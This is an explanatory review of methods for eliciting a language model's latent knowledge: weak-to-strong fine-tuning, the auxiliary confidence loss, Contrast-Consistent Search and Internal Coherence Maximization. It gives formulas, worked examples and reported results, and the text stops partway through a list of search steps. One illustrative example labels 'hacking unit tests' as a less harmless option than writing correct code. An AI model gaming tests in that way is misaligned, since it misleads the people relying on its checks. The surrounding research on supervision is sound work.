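# Combining a few weak labels with unsupervised consistency objectives for elicitation

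## What weak labels and consistency objectives each contribute

A language model learns a lot during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text. Much of this doesn't show when someone simply asks it a question. Elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge or ability it already has on a given task. The standard method is fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples, such as solutions to maths problems marked correct or incorrect. Fine-tuning works well when the labels are right, but it is harder with weak labels, which come from a source less accurate than the model could be, such as a non-expert or a smaller model. Labels that can be assumed correct are called gold labels.

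One way to handle errors in weak labels is to train on the labels anyway and hope that the model generalises past the errors. Another is to drop labels and search for answers that are consistent with each other, so that, for example, a statement and its negation are not both judged true. A consistency objective is a score that rewards such agreement without using labels. Combined methods use labels together with a consistency or confidence objective. Whether they beat plain training on the weak labels depends on what the labels and the objective can each supply that the other lacks.

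*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) points out that scores alone can't show whether training elicited an ability or taught it. Two models can start from the same score and improve by the same amount, even if one had the ability all along and the other had to acquire it. The paper proposes a measure based on the number of bits needed to encode the training labels. The model goes through the n labels in order, and each is encoded using the model's current predictions before the model is updated on it. Subtracting the bits the finished model would need to encode the labels of n fresh examples gives the excess description length, which measures how much usable information training put into the model. Eliciting an existing ability should require little of this information. Research on weak labels mostly assumes, without measuring this,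 that the strong model already represents the task well and the labels only have to identify it.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) built an experiment around this assumption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on gold labels and used its predictions on new examples as weak labels. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those weak labels. They also fine-tuned the large pretrained model on gold labels for the same task and used its performance as a ceiling, a proxy for the most it can do on that task. Naive weak-to-strong fine-tuning trains the student using only ordinary cross-entropy loss on the weak labels.

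The usual summary of the outcome is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. One of the ratio's weaknesses is that it swings widely when the weak score and the ceiling are close together, but it is still the standard measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* to compare methods on a chat-preference task, where two people reached 0.23 after a week of tuning and a team of AI agents reached 0.97.

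Burns and colleagues tested naive fine-tuning on 22 language classification datasets, using a range of models from the GPT-4 family. It recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% with the largest students. On chess puzzles, it recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, which here means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person prefers, it recovered roughly 10%.

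Naive fine-tuning on weak labels needs improving because its cross-entropy loss is lowest for a student that reproduces those labels exactly, including the mistakes. With unlimited data, it should therefore end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Real training runs use limited data and stop well before that. Even so, Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some errors. On reward modelling with a large gap between supervisor and student, the student's accuracy against gold labels rose at first, then fell before training had finished one pass through the data.

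How much a student copies its supervisor's errors depends on whether it can learn a pattern in them. In a synthetic test on science questions, the same team trained weak supervisors on only some of a model's internal features and gave the student all of them, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers perfectly. The student scored barely higher than the supervisor. The team then made equally accurate labels by flipping gold labels at random. The student could find no pattern in these errors, so it averaged them out and scored far above the accuracy of its labels. Two sets of weak labels with the same error rate can therefore produce students with very different accuracy.

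This makes the encouraging results on language tasks harder to interpret. Larger students in the main experiments copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, perhaps because pretraining hadn't prepared them to predict a small language model's mistakes. But pretraining on human text does prepare models well to predict human mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their set-up and the case they care about, in which people supervise models more capable than themselves.

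Besides passing on answers, weak labels can raise the salience of a task, meaning how readily the concept shows up in a model's representations or predictions without any teaching. Researchers can test salience with a probe, a small classifier (usually linear) trained on the model's internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on gold labels reached 72% on the original student, against 82% for full fine-tuning with gold labels. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the student on weak labels before training the probe on gold ones, the probe reached 78%. So the weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, even though some of those labels were wrong.

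### Consistency without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced the best-known consistency objective, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS fits a linear probe to a model's activations without changing the model's weights.

Take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Run both texts through the model and record the activations for each. The most obvious difference between the two sets is only that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so CCS subtracts from each set its own average. The probe then maps each activation to a number between 0 and 1, the supposed probability that the text is true. With p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, the loss for one question is

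(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

and training minimises its average over all questions. The first term enforces consistency: the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. By itself it would accept a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The second term enforces confidence, since it is small only when at least one of the two numbers is near zero. By itself it would accept a probe that outputs 0 for everything. A few values show how the terms work together.

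| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show a limitation of the CCS loss. Both terms stay the same when p⁺ and p⁻ are swapped, so a probe that gets every question right has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong. CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group is "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and kept the more accurate one, which requires gold labels. They also sketch a way to identify the "true" group without labels, using conjunctions of statements. Using a few labels would be simpler, and even weak ones can work. One method from the automated-researcher project gives a CCS probe whichever sign agrees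 with the weak labels on most examples.

With the sign chosen in this generous way, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models, against 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting (asking the model directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer). A probe trained on gold labels reached 83.7%. Prompts full of wrong answers lowered the zero-shot accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not change the accuracy of CCS. At least in that case, the activations contained more accurate answers than the model's output.

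Later papers are more critical of CCS. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that it does not reliably reach a good solution on every dataset. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the means removes the most salient difference between the two versions of a question, but the next most salient difference need not be truth.

### Features other than truth

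*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-no property of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. The probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it does not. Every question then falls in one of the last two rows of the table, so the loss is zero. This contradicts the original case for CCS, which was that truth has a special structure that few other features in a language model would share. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, extends the result to imperfect probes. For any probe, and any way of sorting the questions, another probe with the same loss sorts them that way.

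These theorems are about which probes exist. They do not establish that a linear probe can express the letter-counting rule, or that training would find such a probe. The probe that training finds depends on which features stand out in the activations, and determining that requires experiments.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews and asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether each was positive or negative. They added a remark to each prompt saying that Alice, a character described as an expert, thought the review was positive or negative. They chose her opinion at random, so it carried no information about the review. CCS probes trained on these prompts predicted Alice's opinion well and the actual sentiment poorly. Principal component analysis and k-means, which have no consistency term, gave the same result. As the team notes, the probes may have detected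 only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's remark, rather than an opinion as such. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, and became similarly clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

The experiment is contrived, but the problem also occurs in data where nobody planted the distraction. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning, and specified the target label in the prompt. Most methods followed the more salient feature regardless of the prompt, so they did well when the target was political leaning and badly when it was correctness.

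The opposite failure occurs when the wanted concept is not salient at all. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that break no simple logical rule. ICM did no better than guessing on this dataset. Agreement among a model's own judgements of poetry cannot reveal that a particular person prefers poems that mention the sun, so that information has to come from labels.

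In the Alice experiments, the activations still encoded sentiment, since the supervised probe trained on gold labels worked well, but the consistency objective had no way to select it. Selecting the right feature is the main reason to add labels to a consistency objective, and the number needed depends on how many rival features there are. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a reply, which they attribute to Collin Burns, that a model may have few enough truth-like features to list and check. If so, few labels would be needed. Choosing among a thousand candidates takes about ten bits of information, which ten well-chosen yes-no labels could in principle supply. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the features are so few, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and individuals helps a model predict internet text, and each such set of beliefs is about as self-consistent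 as the truth.

That argument applies most strongly when the labels are weak, because "what the supervisor would answer" is itself such a feature. It takes opposite values on a statement and its negation, so it passes the consistency test, and it fits the supervisor's labels better than the truth does. If the strong model represents it saliently, both the labels and the consistency objective favour it, so combining them gives no protection. A combined method is most likely to work when the strong model represents no regular pattern in the supervisor's errors, so the errors don't form a coherent alternative to the truth.

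Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a formula for how labels and consistency should trade off. Let π be one complete set of answers to all the questions, and P(π) the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set when it predicts the answers one after another, each in light of the earlier ones. With N labels, the recommended π is the one that maximises

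(share of the N labels that π matches) − √[(−2 log₂ P(π) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

where δ is the tolerated chance that the underlying guarantee fails. The second part is a penalty on incoherent answers, and it shrinks as N grows. Take δ = 0.05 and two sets of answers, one costing 100 bits under the model and the other 120. With 100 labels, the less coherent set has to match about 9 percentage points more of them to win. With 10,000 labels, 1 point is enough. So consistency should count for most when labels are scarce. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best prior P, in terms of a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, is the one closest to the process that generated the data, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest anyone has. They did not test it head to head against other regularisers. More to the point here, their theory takes the labels to be correct. With weak labels, the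 shrinking penalty means that more data pulls the solution towards the supervisor's mistakes.

### Where labels can enter

Existing combined methods bring in labels at five different points.

- As the main loss, with a second term beside it. The auxiliary confidence loss from the weak-to-strong paper is of this kind: it rewards the strong student for confidence in its own current prediction, even against the weak label.
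- As starting or fixed points of a search. ICM starts from a few examples with random labels, typically eight, and real labels could take their place.
- As a second loss on other data. Canavan and colleagues train probes with gold labels on an easy task and a consistency objective on unlabelled examples of the hard one.
- As evidence to correct or reweight. One method in the automated-researcher project estimates how the weak supervisor's error rate varies from example to example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine each weak label with the strong model's own leaning.
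- As part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, reward a model for matching the gold answer on a small set of maths questions, and on the rest for matching the majority of its own sampled answers. The majority reward alone can reinforce a wrong consensus until the model gives the wrong answer with confidence.

Some of these methods use weak labels on all the training data and others use a handful of gold labels, and results for one kind are weak evidence about the other. Suppose the labels are needed to distinguish the truth from a rival feature. Eight gold labels will almost always expose a rival that matches the truth only half the time, because its chance of fitting all eight is 1 in 256. A rival that matches the truth on 90% of examples has a 43% chance of fitting all eight, which more gold labels would reduce. With 10,000 weak labels, 60%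 of them correct, the truth fits 60% of the labels and "what the supervisor would answer" fits all of them. The labels therefore favor the supervisor's answer over the truth, and collecting another 10,000 would not change that.

Whether weak or gold labels are the better purchase also depends on the budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) set notional prices of $1 for a gold label and $0.10 for a weak one, and fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on weak labels first and then on gold labels. With $65, buying only weak labels worked best and gave 70% accuracy. With $257, the best mix was nine weak labels for every gold one, which gave 77%. With $4,097, buying only gold labels worked best and gave 87%. The balance also depends on model size. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 256 to 1,024 gold examples did not reliably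 elicit the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but they elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's.

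## Adding a confidence term to weak-label training

The auxiliary confidence loss is the simplest combined method. It trains the student towards a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer, so the student can keep an answer that differs from the weak label. It needs no labels beyond the weak ones and, unlike CCS, doesn't compare answers to related questions.

### The loss, the threshold and the schedule

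Take a yes-no task. Let f be the student's probability that the answer is "yes", and w the weak label, which is also a probability because the supervisor's predictions serve as labels without rounding. Burns and colleagues train the student with

L = CE(f, (1 − α)·w + α·f̂)

where CE(f, q) = −q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f) is the cross-entropy between a prediction f and a target q. The hardened prediction f̂ is 1 if f is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student's own answer counts, and α = 0 gives naive fine-tuning. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the loss also equals (1 − α)·CE(f, w) + α·CE(f, f̂), which is the ordinary loss, scaled down, plus a confidence term.

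The gradient with respect to the student's log-odds is f minus the target, so each training step moves f towards the target. Suppose f, the student's probability of "yes", is 0.7, the weak label is 0.4, and α and t are both 0.5. Because 0.7 is above t, the student's answer hardens to 1, and the target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. The gradient is then zero, so the student doesn't change. In naive training the gradient would be 0.3, which would pull the student towards 0.4 and so from "yes" to "no".

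In practice, Burns and colleagues reset t for every batch so that exactly half of the student's predictions lie above it. If t were fixed at 0.5, a student could satisfy the confidence term perfectly by predicting "yes" for everything. In a batch with predictions of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for example, a threshold of 0.5 hardens all four to "yes", while the median, 0.75, hardens two to "yes" and two to "no". With a threshold of 0.75 in the worked example, the student's 0.7 hardens to "no", the target becomes 0.2, and the loss pulls the prediction down harder than naive training would.

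Half is the right share only because the datasets had balanced classes. For other data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share from the weak labels. Balancing made little difference on most datasets but a large difference on a few, and related confidence losses did badly on highly imbalanced data or without balancing. Balancing is practical only for tasks with a small set of possible answers. It also uses information about how common each answer is, which the naive loss does not, so some of the gain over naive training may come from that information.

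The weight α starts at 0 and rises linearly over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. This gives the student time to learn the task from the weak labels before its own answers start to count.

### When a disagreement survives

Whether a student can hold out against its supervisor depends on where the target lies. Suppose the student currently says "yes", meaning f > t, and the weak label says "no". The target is (1 − α)·w + α. If that is above t, training on this example leaves the student on the "yes" side, and if it is below t, training eventually pulls the student over to "no". The disagreement therefore survives when

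w > (t − α) / (1 − α)

By the same reasoning, a student's "no" remains a "no" despite a weak "yes" when w < t / (1 − α). With t = 0.5, the first condition works out as follows.

| α | A student's "yes" survives if the weak label is above | Target if the weak label is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 (so no disagreement survives) | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | no minimum | 0.75 |

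Whether the student can overrule the weak supervisor depends on α. When α is 0.25, a student that answers "yes" can overrule the supervisor only if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability between a third and a half. At 0.5, the student can overrule any supervisor that isn't completely certain, and above 0.5, no weak label can reverse the student's answer on that example. With the schedule for the largest students, α passes 0.5 after about 13% of training.

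This arithmetic treats each example in isolation. In a real network, all examples share the same weights, so training on one example can still flip the student's answer to another. The moving threshold can also flip answers. Still, the arithmetic shows that the student's answers early in training matter a lot, because later weak labels have much less power to change them.

### Relation to entropy minimisation

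Burns and colleagues connect the loss to conditional entropy minimisation, which Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2004 for learning from both labelled and unlabelled data. Conditional entropy minimisation penalises the entropy of the model's predictions on unlabelled examples. Entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1, so the penalty moves the boundary between classes away from regions where examples are dense. If the confidence term used f as its target, without hardening, it would be α·CE(f, f), which is α times the entropy of the prediction.

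Hardening makes more difference than this suggests. With the threshold at 0.5, the hardened term pushes hardest on predictions near 0.5. Its push (before weighting by α) is 0.5 just above the threshold and falls to 0.1 by f = 0.9. An entropy penalty has no push at f = 0.5 and peaks at about 0.22 near f = 0.82. In the worked example, the weak label pulls the student down by 0.15, while the entropy penalty, weighted by 0.5, pushes it up by only 0.09. The prediction therefore falls past 0.5, where the penalty starts pushing it down as well, and settles near 0.18, well below the weak label. With the same α, the hardened version would leave it at 0.7.

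That may be why the entropy penalty did worse. In preliminary experiments by Burns and colleagues, entropy and squared-distance penalties helped when they trained only linear probes, but were generally less useful than the hardened loss in full fine-tuning. They also tried a target proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities. For a student at 0.7 and a weak label of 0.4, the target is 0.61. This target always pulls the student towards the weak label's side, but hardly moves a very confident student. With the same weak label, a student at 0.99 gets a target of 0.985. This method beat naive training on two language tasks but fell short of the main loss. It needs no batch threshold, so it might extend to tasks where the model writes out an answer.

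### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested the loss on the same language tasks and models as naive fine-tuning. The median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, and the student recovered almost the whole gap on many datasets. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than naive training. It also didn't help on some datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with gold labels.

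They had tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so the GPT-4 result is not just a product of tuning on that model. The trend with size is harder to interpret because the largest students had α = 0.75 and the others had 0.5. By the table above, no weak label can override a student at 0.75, but a fully certain label can bring a student at 0.5 to the threshold. Some of the apparent effect of scale could therefore be an effect of α.

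With this loss, students also agreed with their supervisors less often, and most of the drop came on examples where the supervisor was wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, students matched the gold labels more often than they matched the weak labels they had trained on. Students also gained less from early stopping against gold labels, which suggests that they learned fewer of the supervisor's errors late in training.

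In the experiments above, the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues also tested the opposite extreme by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's answer and asked the student what it thought, so the student could copy the supervisor just by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell from roughly 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 for naive training, and from roughly 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108 for the confidence loss. The confidence loss still produced gains on several tasks.

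The survival condition helps explain this. The confidence term protects whatever answer the student holds when α becomes large. If the student has learned to copy the supervisor by then, f̂ and w agree, and the term makes the student more confident in the copied answer. The loss works only if there is a period when the student has learned the task but not yet the supervisor's errors, which is more likely when those errors take longer to learn. In other tests by the same team, students learned simple error patterns, such as wrong labels on the longest prompts, much faster than they learned a real weak model's mistakes. Students may also learn human errors quickly, because pretraining prepares models to predict them.

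### The EleutherAI replication

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise the larger Llama 3 8B. The team added a few datasets to the original ones and dropped four on which every model was nearly perfect, leaving 21. They set α to 0.5 and scored models by ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one. Because they processed examples one at a time, they used the median of the last 32 predictions as the threshold.

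The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. A one-sided paired t-test gave p = .135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave p = .079. EleutherAI call this weak evidence of a positive effect on a typical dataset. The win count alone looks stronger, since 21 fair coin tosses would give 16 or more heads only about 1.3% of the time. The two tests also account for the size of the differences and are less favourable, so the few losses must have been large relative to the wins. Such losses matter to anyone choosing a method for a single task without gold labels to check the result.

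Two variants, the entropy penalty and a "confidence window", did no better. The confidence window kept ordinary cross-entropy on the weak labels but skipped examples where the student was already confident. Skipping an example removes the weak label's influence but doesn't train the student towards its own answer. The team also relabelled the training data with the trained student and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but two rounds of this brought no consistent gain.

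### Does model scale explain the difference?

EleutherAI suggest that the size of the student might explain why the gain was small at 8 billion parameters, compared with a jump from 25% to 80% with GPT-4. They assume that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of model size, which gives their student about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute. The original experiments also showed little effect in that range. This estimate is rough and probably a good deal too low, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on an unusually large amount of text for its size.

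Later tests with somewhat larger students give mixed support. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used Qwen-14B as the student and ran the confidence loss as a baseline for their own method, usually with α at 0.5. They got the following PGRs.

| Task | GPT-2 supervisor, naive | GPT-2 supervisor, confidence loss | Qwen-1.8B supervisor, naive | Qwen-1.8B supervisor, confidence loss |
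|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 46% | 61% | 45% | 59% |
| BoolQ (yes-no reading questions) | 4% | −11% | 18% | 33% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 21% | 27% | 21% | 21% |

Gains of about 15 points on SciQ show that the loss can noticeably help models much smaller than GPT-4. Averaged over the three tasks, though, the improvement was 2 points with the GPT-2 supervisor and 10 with Qwen-1.8B, far smaller than the original improvement. The average gain was also smaller where the gap between supervisor and student was wider, the reverse of the original trend. This is mostly because of BoolQ, and three tasks are too few to establish a trend either way.

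Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, compared the confidence loss with cross-entropy on two preference datasets of paired chatbot replies. On HH-RLHF, which they used for helpfulness, the confidence loss gave higher accuracy in all six pairings of supervisor and student. The gains grew with student size, from at most 0.15 points for GPT-2-family students to 0.35 for Qwen-7B and 1.3 to 1.7 for Qwen-14B. On the harmlessness dataset, CAI-Harmless, it gave lower accuracy in five of the six pairings, including drops of 0.3 to 0.4 points for both Qwen-14B students. Accuracy there was already around 96%, so there was little room to improve. Scale seems to amplify the effect of the confidence term on these datasets, and whether it helps depends on the task.

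*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with overlapping authorship, found that the loss gave a slight gain on CAI-Harmless with GPT-2-family models. The study used an α of only 0.2 because the confidence term made training unstable with small batches. If the threshold is near 0.5, the loss at this α supports a student's "yes" only when the weak label is above 0.375, so a small gain is about what one would expect.

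Scale is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but α, the dataset and the quality of the supervisor also varied between these studies. Separating their effects would require varying student size while keeping α and the supervisor fixed. The largest student in any of these experiments is the 2023 version of GPT-4, so they provide little direct evidence about current models.

### Later variants

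Researchers have since changed the loss in several ways. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reviews two of them. An adaptive version adjusts the balance between the supervisor and the student during training, and a Bayesian version draws on several supervisors. The adaptive version was developed for vision models. When Lang and colleagues tried it on their language tasks, it did worse than the fixed version in four of six comparisons. On CosmosQA with the GPT-2 supervisor, it recovered 3% of the gap, while the fixed version recovered 27%.

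A more successful change is to replace ordinary cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy, which uses the student's prediction f as the target and the weak label w as the prediction. The loss becomes −f log w − (1 − f) log(1 − w). This is linear in f, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1, which makes the student confident without a separate term. The weak label still determines the direction of the gradient with respect to the student's logit, but the gradient's size is proportional to f(1 − f), so a student that confidently disagrees barely moves. For a student at 0.7 and a weak label of 0.4, the gradient is 0.09, compared with 0.3 under ordinary cross-entropy.

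Yao and colleagues found that reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12 settings with GPT-2-family models. Adding the confidence term also worked consistently better with reverse cross-entropy than with the ordinary loss. With the Pythia family, however, reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12 settings. Xu and colleagues got their best accuracies by combining the two cross-entropies, for example by using the reverse one where the supervisor is unsure and the ordinary one elsewhere. They note that these losses are more practical because they depend only on the supervisor's confidence, while the auxiliary confidence loss needs careful tuning of its warm-up.

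### What theory says about confidence

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for wanting a confident student. They prove a bound that, for average cross-entropy against gold labels, has the form

student's loss ≤ supervisor's loss − R + H + ε

Here R is the reverse cross-entropy between the weak labels and the student's predictions, H is the average entropy of the student's predictions, and ε is an error term. A more confident student has a lower H and so, other things being equal, a better bound. They present the auxiliary confidence loss as an example of training that lowers H.

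Other things are rarely equal, however. R − H measures how far the student's predictions are from the supervisor's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), so the bound means that the student beats its supervisor by at least the size of their disagreement, minus ε. One of the two factors multiplied to give ε is the student's distance from the gold labels. A student that becomes confident in wrong answers lowers H but increases that distance. Under the theorem, any gain comes from disagreement with the supervisor, but a given disagreement may be good or bad, so the confidence loss could help or hurt.

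### When the student starts out confidently wrong

The confidence term reinforces the student's answer whether it is right or wrong, which is a problem when the weak label is right and the student is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", the weak label is 0.6, and the student starts at 0.2. Naive training would move the student to 0.6 and correct it. With α = 0.5 and t = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3, so the student stays wrong. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.15, so training increases the student's confidence in the wrong answer.

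The warm-up gives some protection. By the second survival condition, a weak label of 0.6 can overturn the student's "no" as long as α is below 1 − 0.5/0.6, or one sixth. If α rises linearly to 0.5 over the first 20% of training, it passes one sixth after about 7% of training. For a correct weak label of 0.9, the limit is higher, and α doesn't reach it until about 18%.

On a yes-no task, preserving the student's answers once α becomes large improves accuracy over copying the weak labels if the student is already more accurate than those labels. Suppose the two disagree on 200 of 1,000 examples at that point. They are equally accurate on the 800 where they agree, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 200. If the student is right on 120 of those, preserving its answers gives 40 more correct answers than copying the labels would, but if it is right on only 80, the result is 40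 fewer. In practice, naive training doesn't copy the labels fully, so the student's lead needs to be a bit larger than this comparison suggests.

The BoolQ results fit this rule. With GPT-2 as supervisor, the weak labels were 64.9% accurate and the naive student reached only 65.9%, so it had hardly any good disagreements to protect. The confidence loss lowered its accuracy to 62.2%, below its supervisor's. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, the weak labels were 78.9% accurate, and the loss raised the same student's accuracy from 80.9% to 82.5%. Another possible explanation for the failure with GPT-2 is that the student collapsed onto one answer, which the balancing threshold is meant to prevent. About 62% of BoolQ questions have the answer "yes", so a student that always said "yes" would score about the same as this one did if Lang and colleagues kept that proportion in their test set.

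Confident mistakes also spread to similar examples, because the student trains on its own hardened predictions. Similarly, EleutherAI would expect a student retrained on its own labels for many rounds to converge on whatever function is most salient to it, whether or not that function relates to the task. The confidence term could fail the way CCS did on the Alice prompts if the weak labels don't move the student off the wrong salient feature during the warm-up.

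Spurious correlations are a natural source of such features. For example, most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. It will then be confidently wrong about a camel on grass. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) proves that, in a simplified regression model, a student can fail to beat its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels if atypical cases are more or less common in the student's data than in the supervisor's training data.

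Their remedy still relies on the student's confidence, but only after a full round of training on the weak labels, whereas the auxiliary loss uses the student's answers almost from the start. They then retrain the student on only the examples where it is most confident, with a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. This improved on plain weak-to-strong training across several image benchmarks and ten pairs of models, so confidence can be a useful signal even where spurious features are present.

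Lang and colleagues address the problem more directly by training the student to estimate whether its answers are correct. They have it answer questions from a different dataset, mark the answers against gold labels, and train an extra output to predict which ones are right. On the target task, the student trains on its own answers where this estimate is above 0.8. Elsewhere it trains on weak labels, smoothed by averaging with the labels of similar examples. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, where the confidence loss scored −11%, this method recovered 15% of the gap. It beat the confidence loss in all six comparisons, though it learns from gold labels and the confidence loss doesn't. The result suggests that a small amount of reliable evidence about when to trust the student is more useful than the student's own confidence.

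Finally, a student can be "confidently wrong" because the labels contain something it had no way of knowing. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) includes a test in which a weak teacher's answers were meant to teach GPT-4o-mini a new style. The researchers couldn't change the closed model's loss, so they imitated the confidence term by giving the student each question twice, once with the teacher's answer and once with the student's own. Accuracy went up, but the student learned less of the style. A confidence term would be expected to have the same effect with the poems about the sun, because rewarding the student for trusting its own taste would slow its learning of a different one.

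## Giving a consistency search a few starting or fixed labels

The confidence loss needs a weak label for every training example, but a consistency search such as ICM (Internal Coherence Maximization) can work with far fewer. What real labels can contribute depends on how the search works and whether it is allowed to change them.

### How ICM searches for labels

ICM assigns true-or-false labels to claims. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, each claim is a proposed solution, and a pretrained model gives a probability that it is true or false. To score a set D of labelled claims, ICM hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the log-probability of the hidden label. The sum is the mutual predictability:

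P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

This is high when the labels follow one concept that the model recognises. It is also high when every label is "true", since each is then easy to guess from the rest. To exclude such solutions, ICM adds a simple logical rule. Two solutions with different answers can't both be correct, for example, and reply A can't be better than reply B while B is better than A. With I(D) as the count of contradictions, the full score is

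U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels. The sum counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction lowers the score by only 2 points. When α is 50, a drop in one label's probability from 0.50 to 0.48 lowers the score by about the same amount. Maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

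The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating a program's automatic checks) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The logical rule requires opposite labels for statements 1 and 2, and for 3 and 4. That leaves four of the 16 possible labellings.

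| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Pattern |
|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | Honesty and correct code are the harmless options |
| True, false, true, false | Lying and cheating are the harmless options |
| False, true, true, false | Mixed |
| True, false, false, true | Mixed |

The first labelling scores best because the model, given that statement 2 is marked true, predicts that statement 4 is true as well. The second also follows a single pattern, but it conflicts with how the model interprets "harmless". The wording of the claims therefore helps distinguish a labelling from its reverse, which the CCS loss cannot do.

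A thousand claims have too many possible labellings to check every one, so ICM uses a form of simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a change that worsens the score, especially early on.

1. Pick K = 8 claims at random, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims with a logical link to labelled ones get extra weight, for example 100 times the usual amount.
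3. Give it the label that the model finds likeliest in light of all the other current labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try each consistent pair of labels for the two claims involved, and adopt the best pair if it raises the score.
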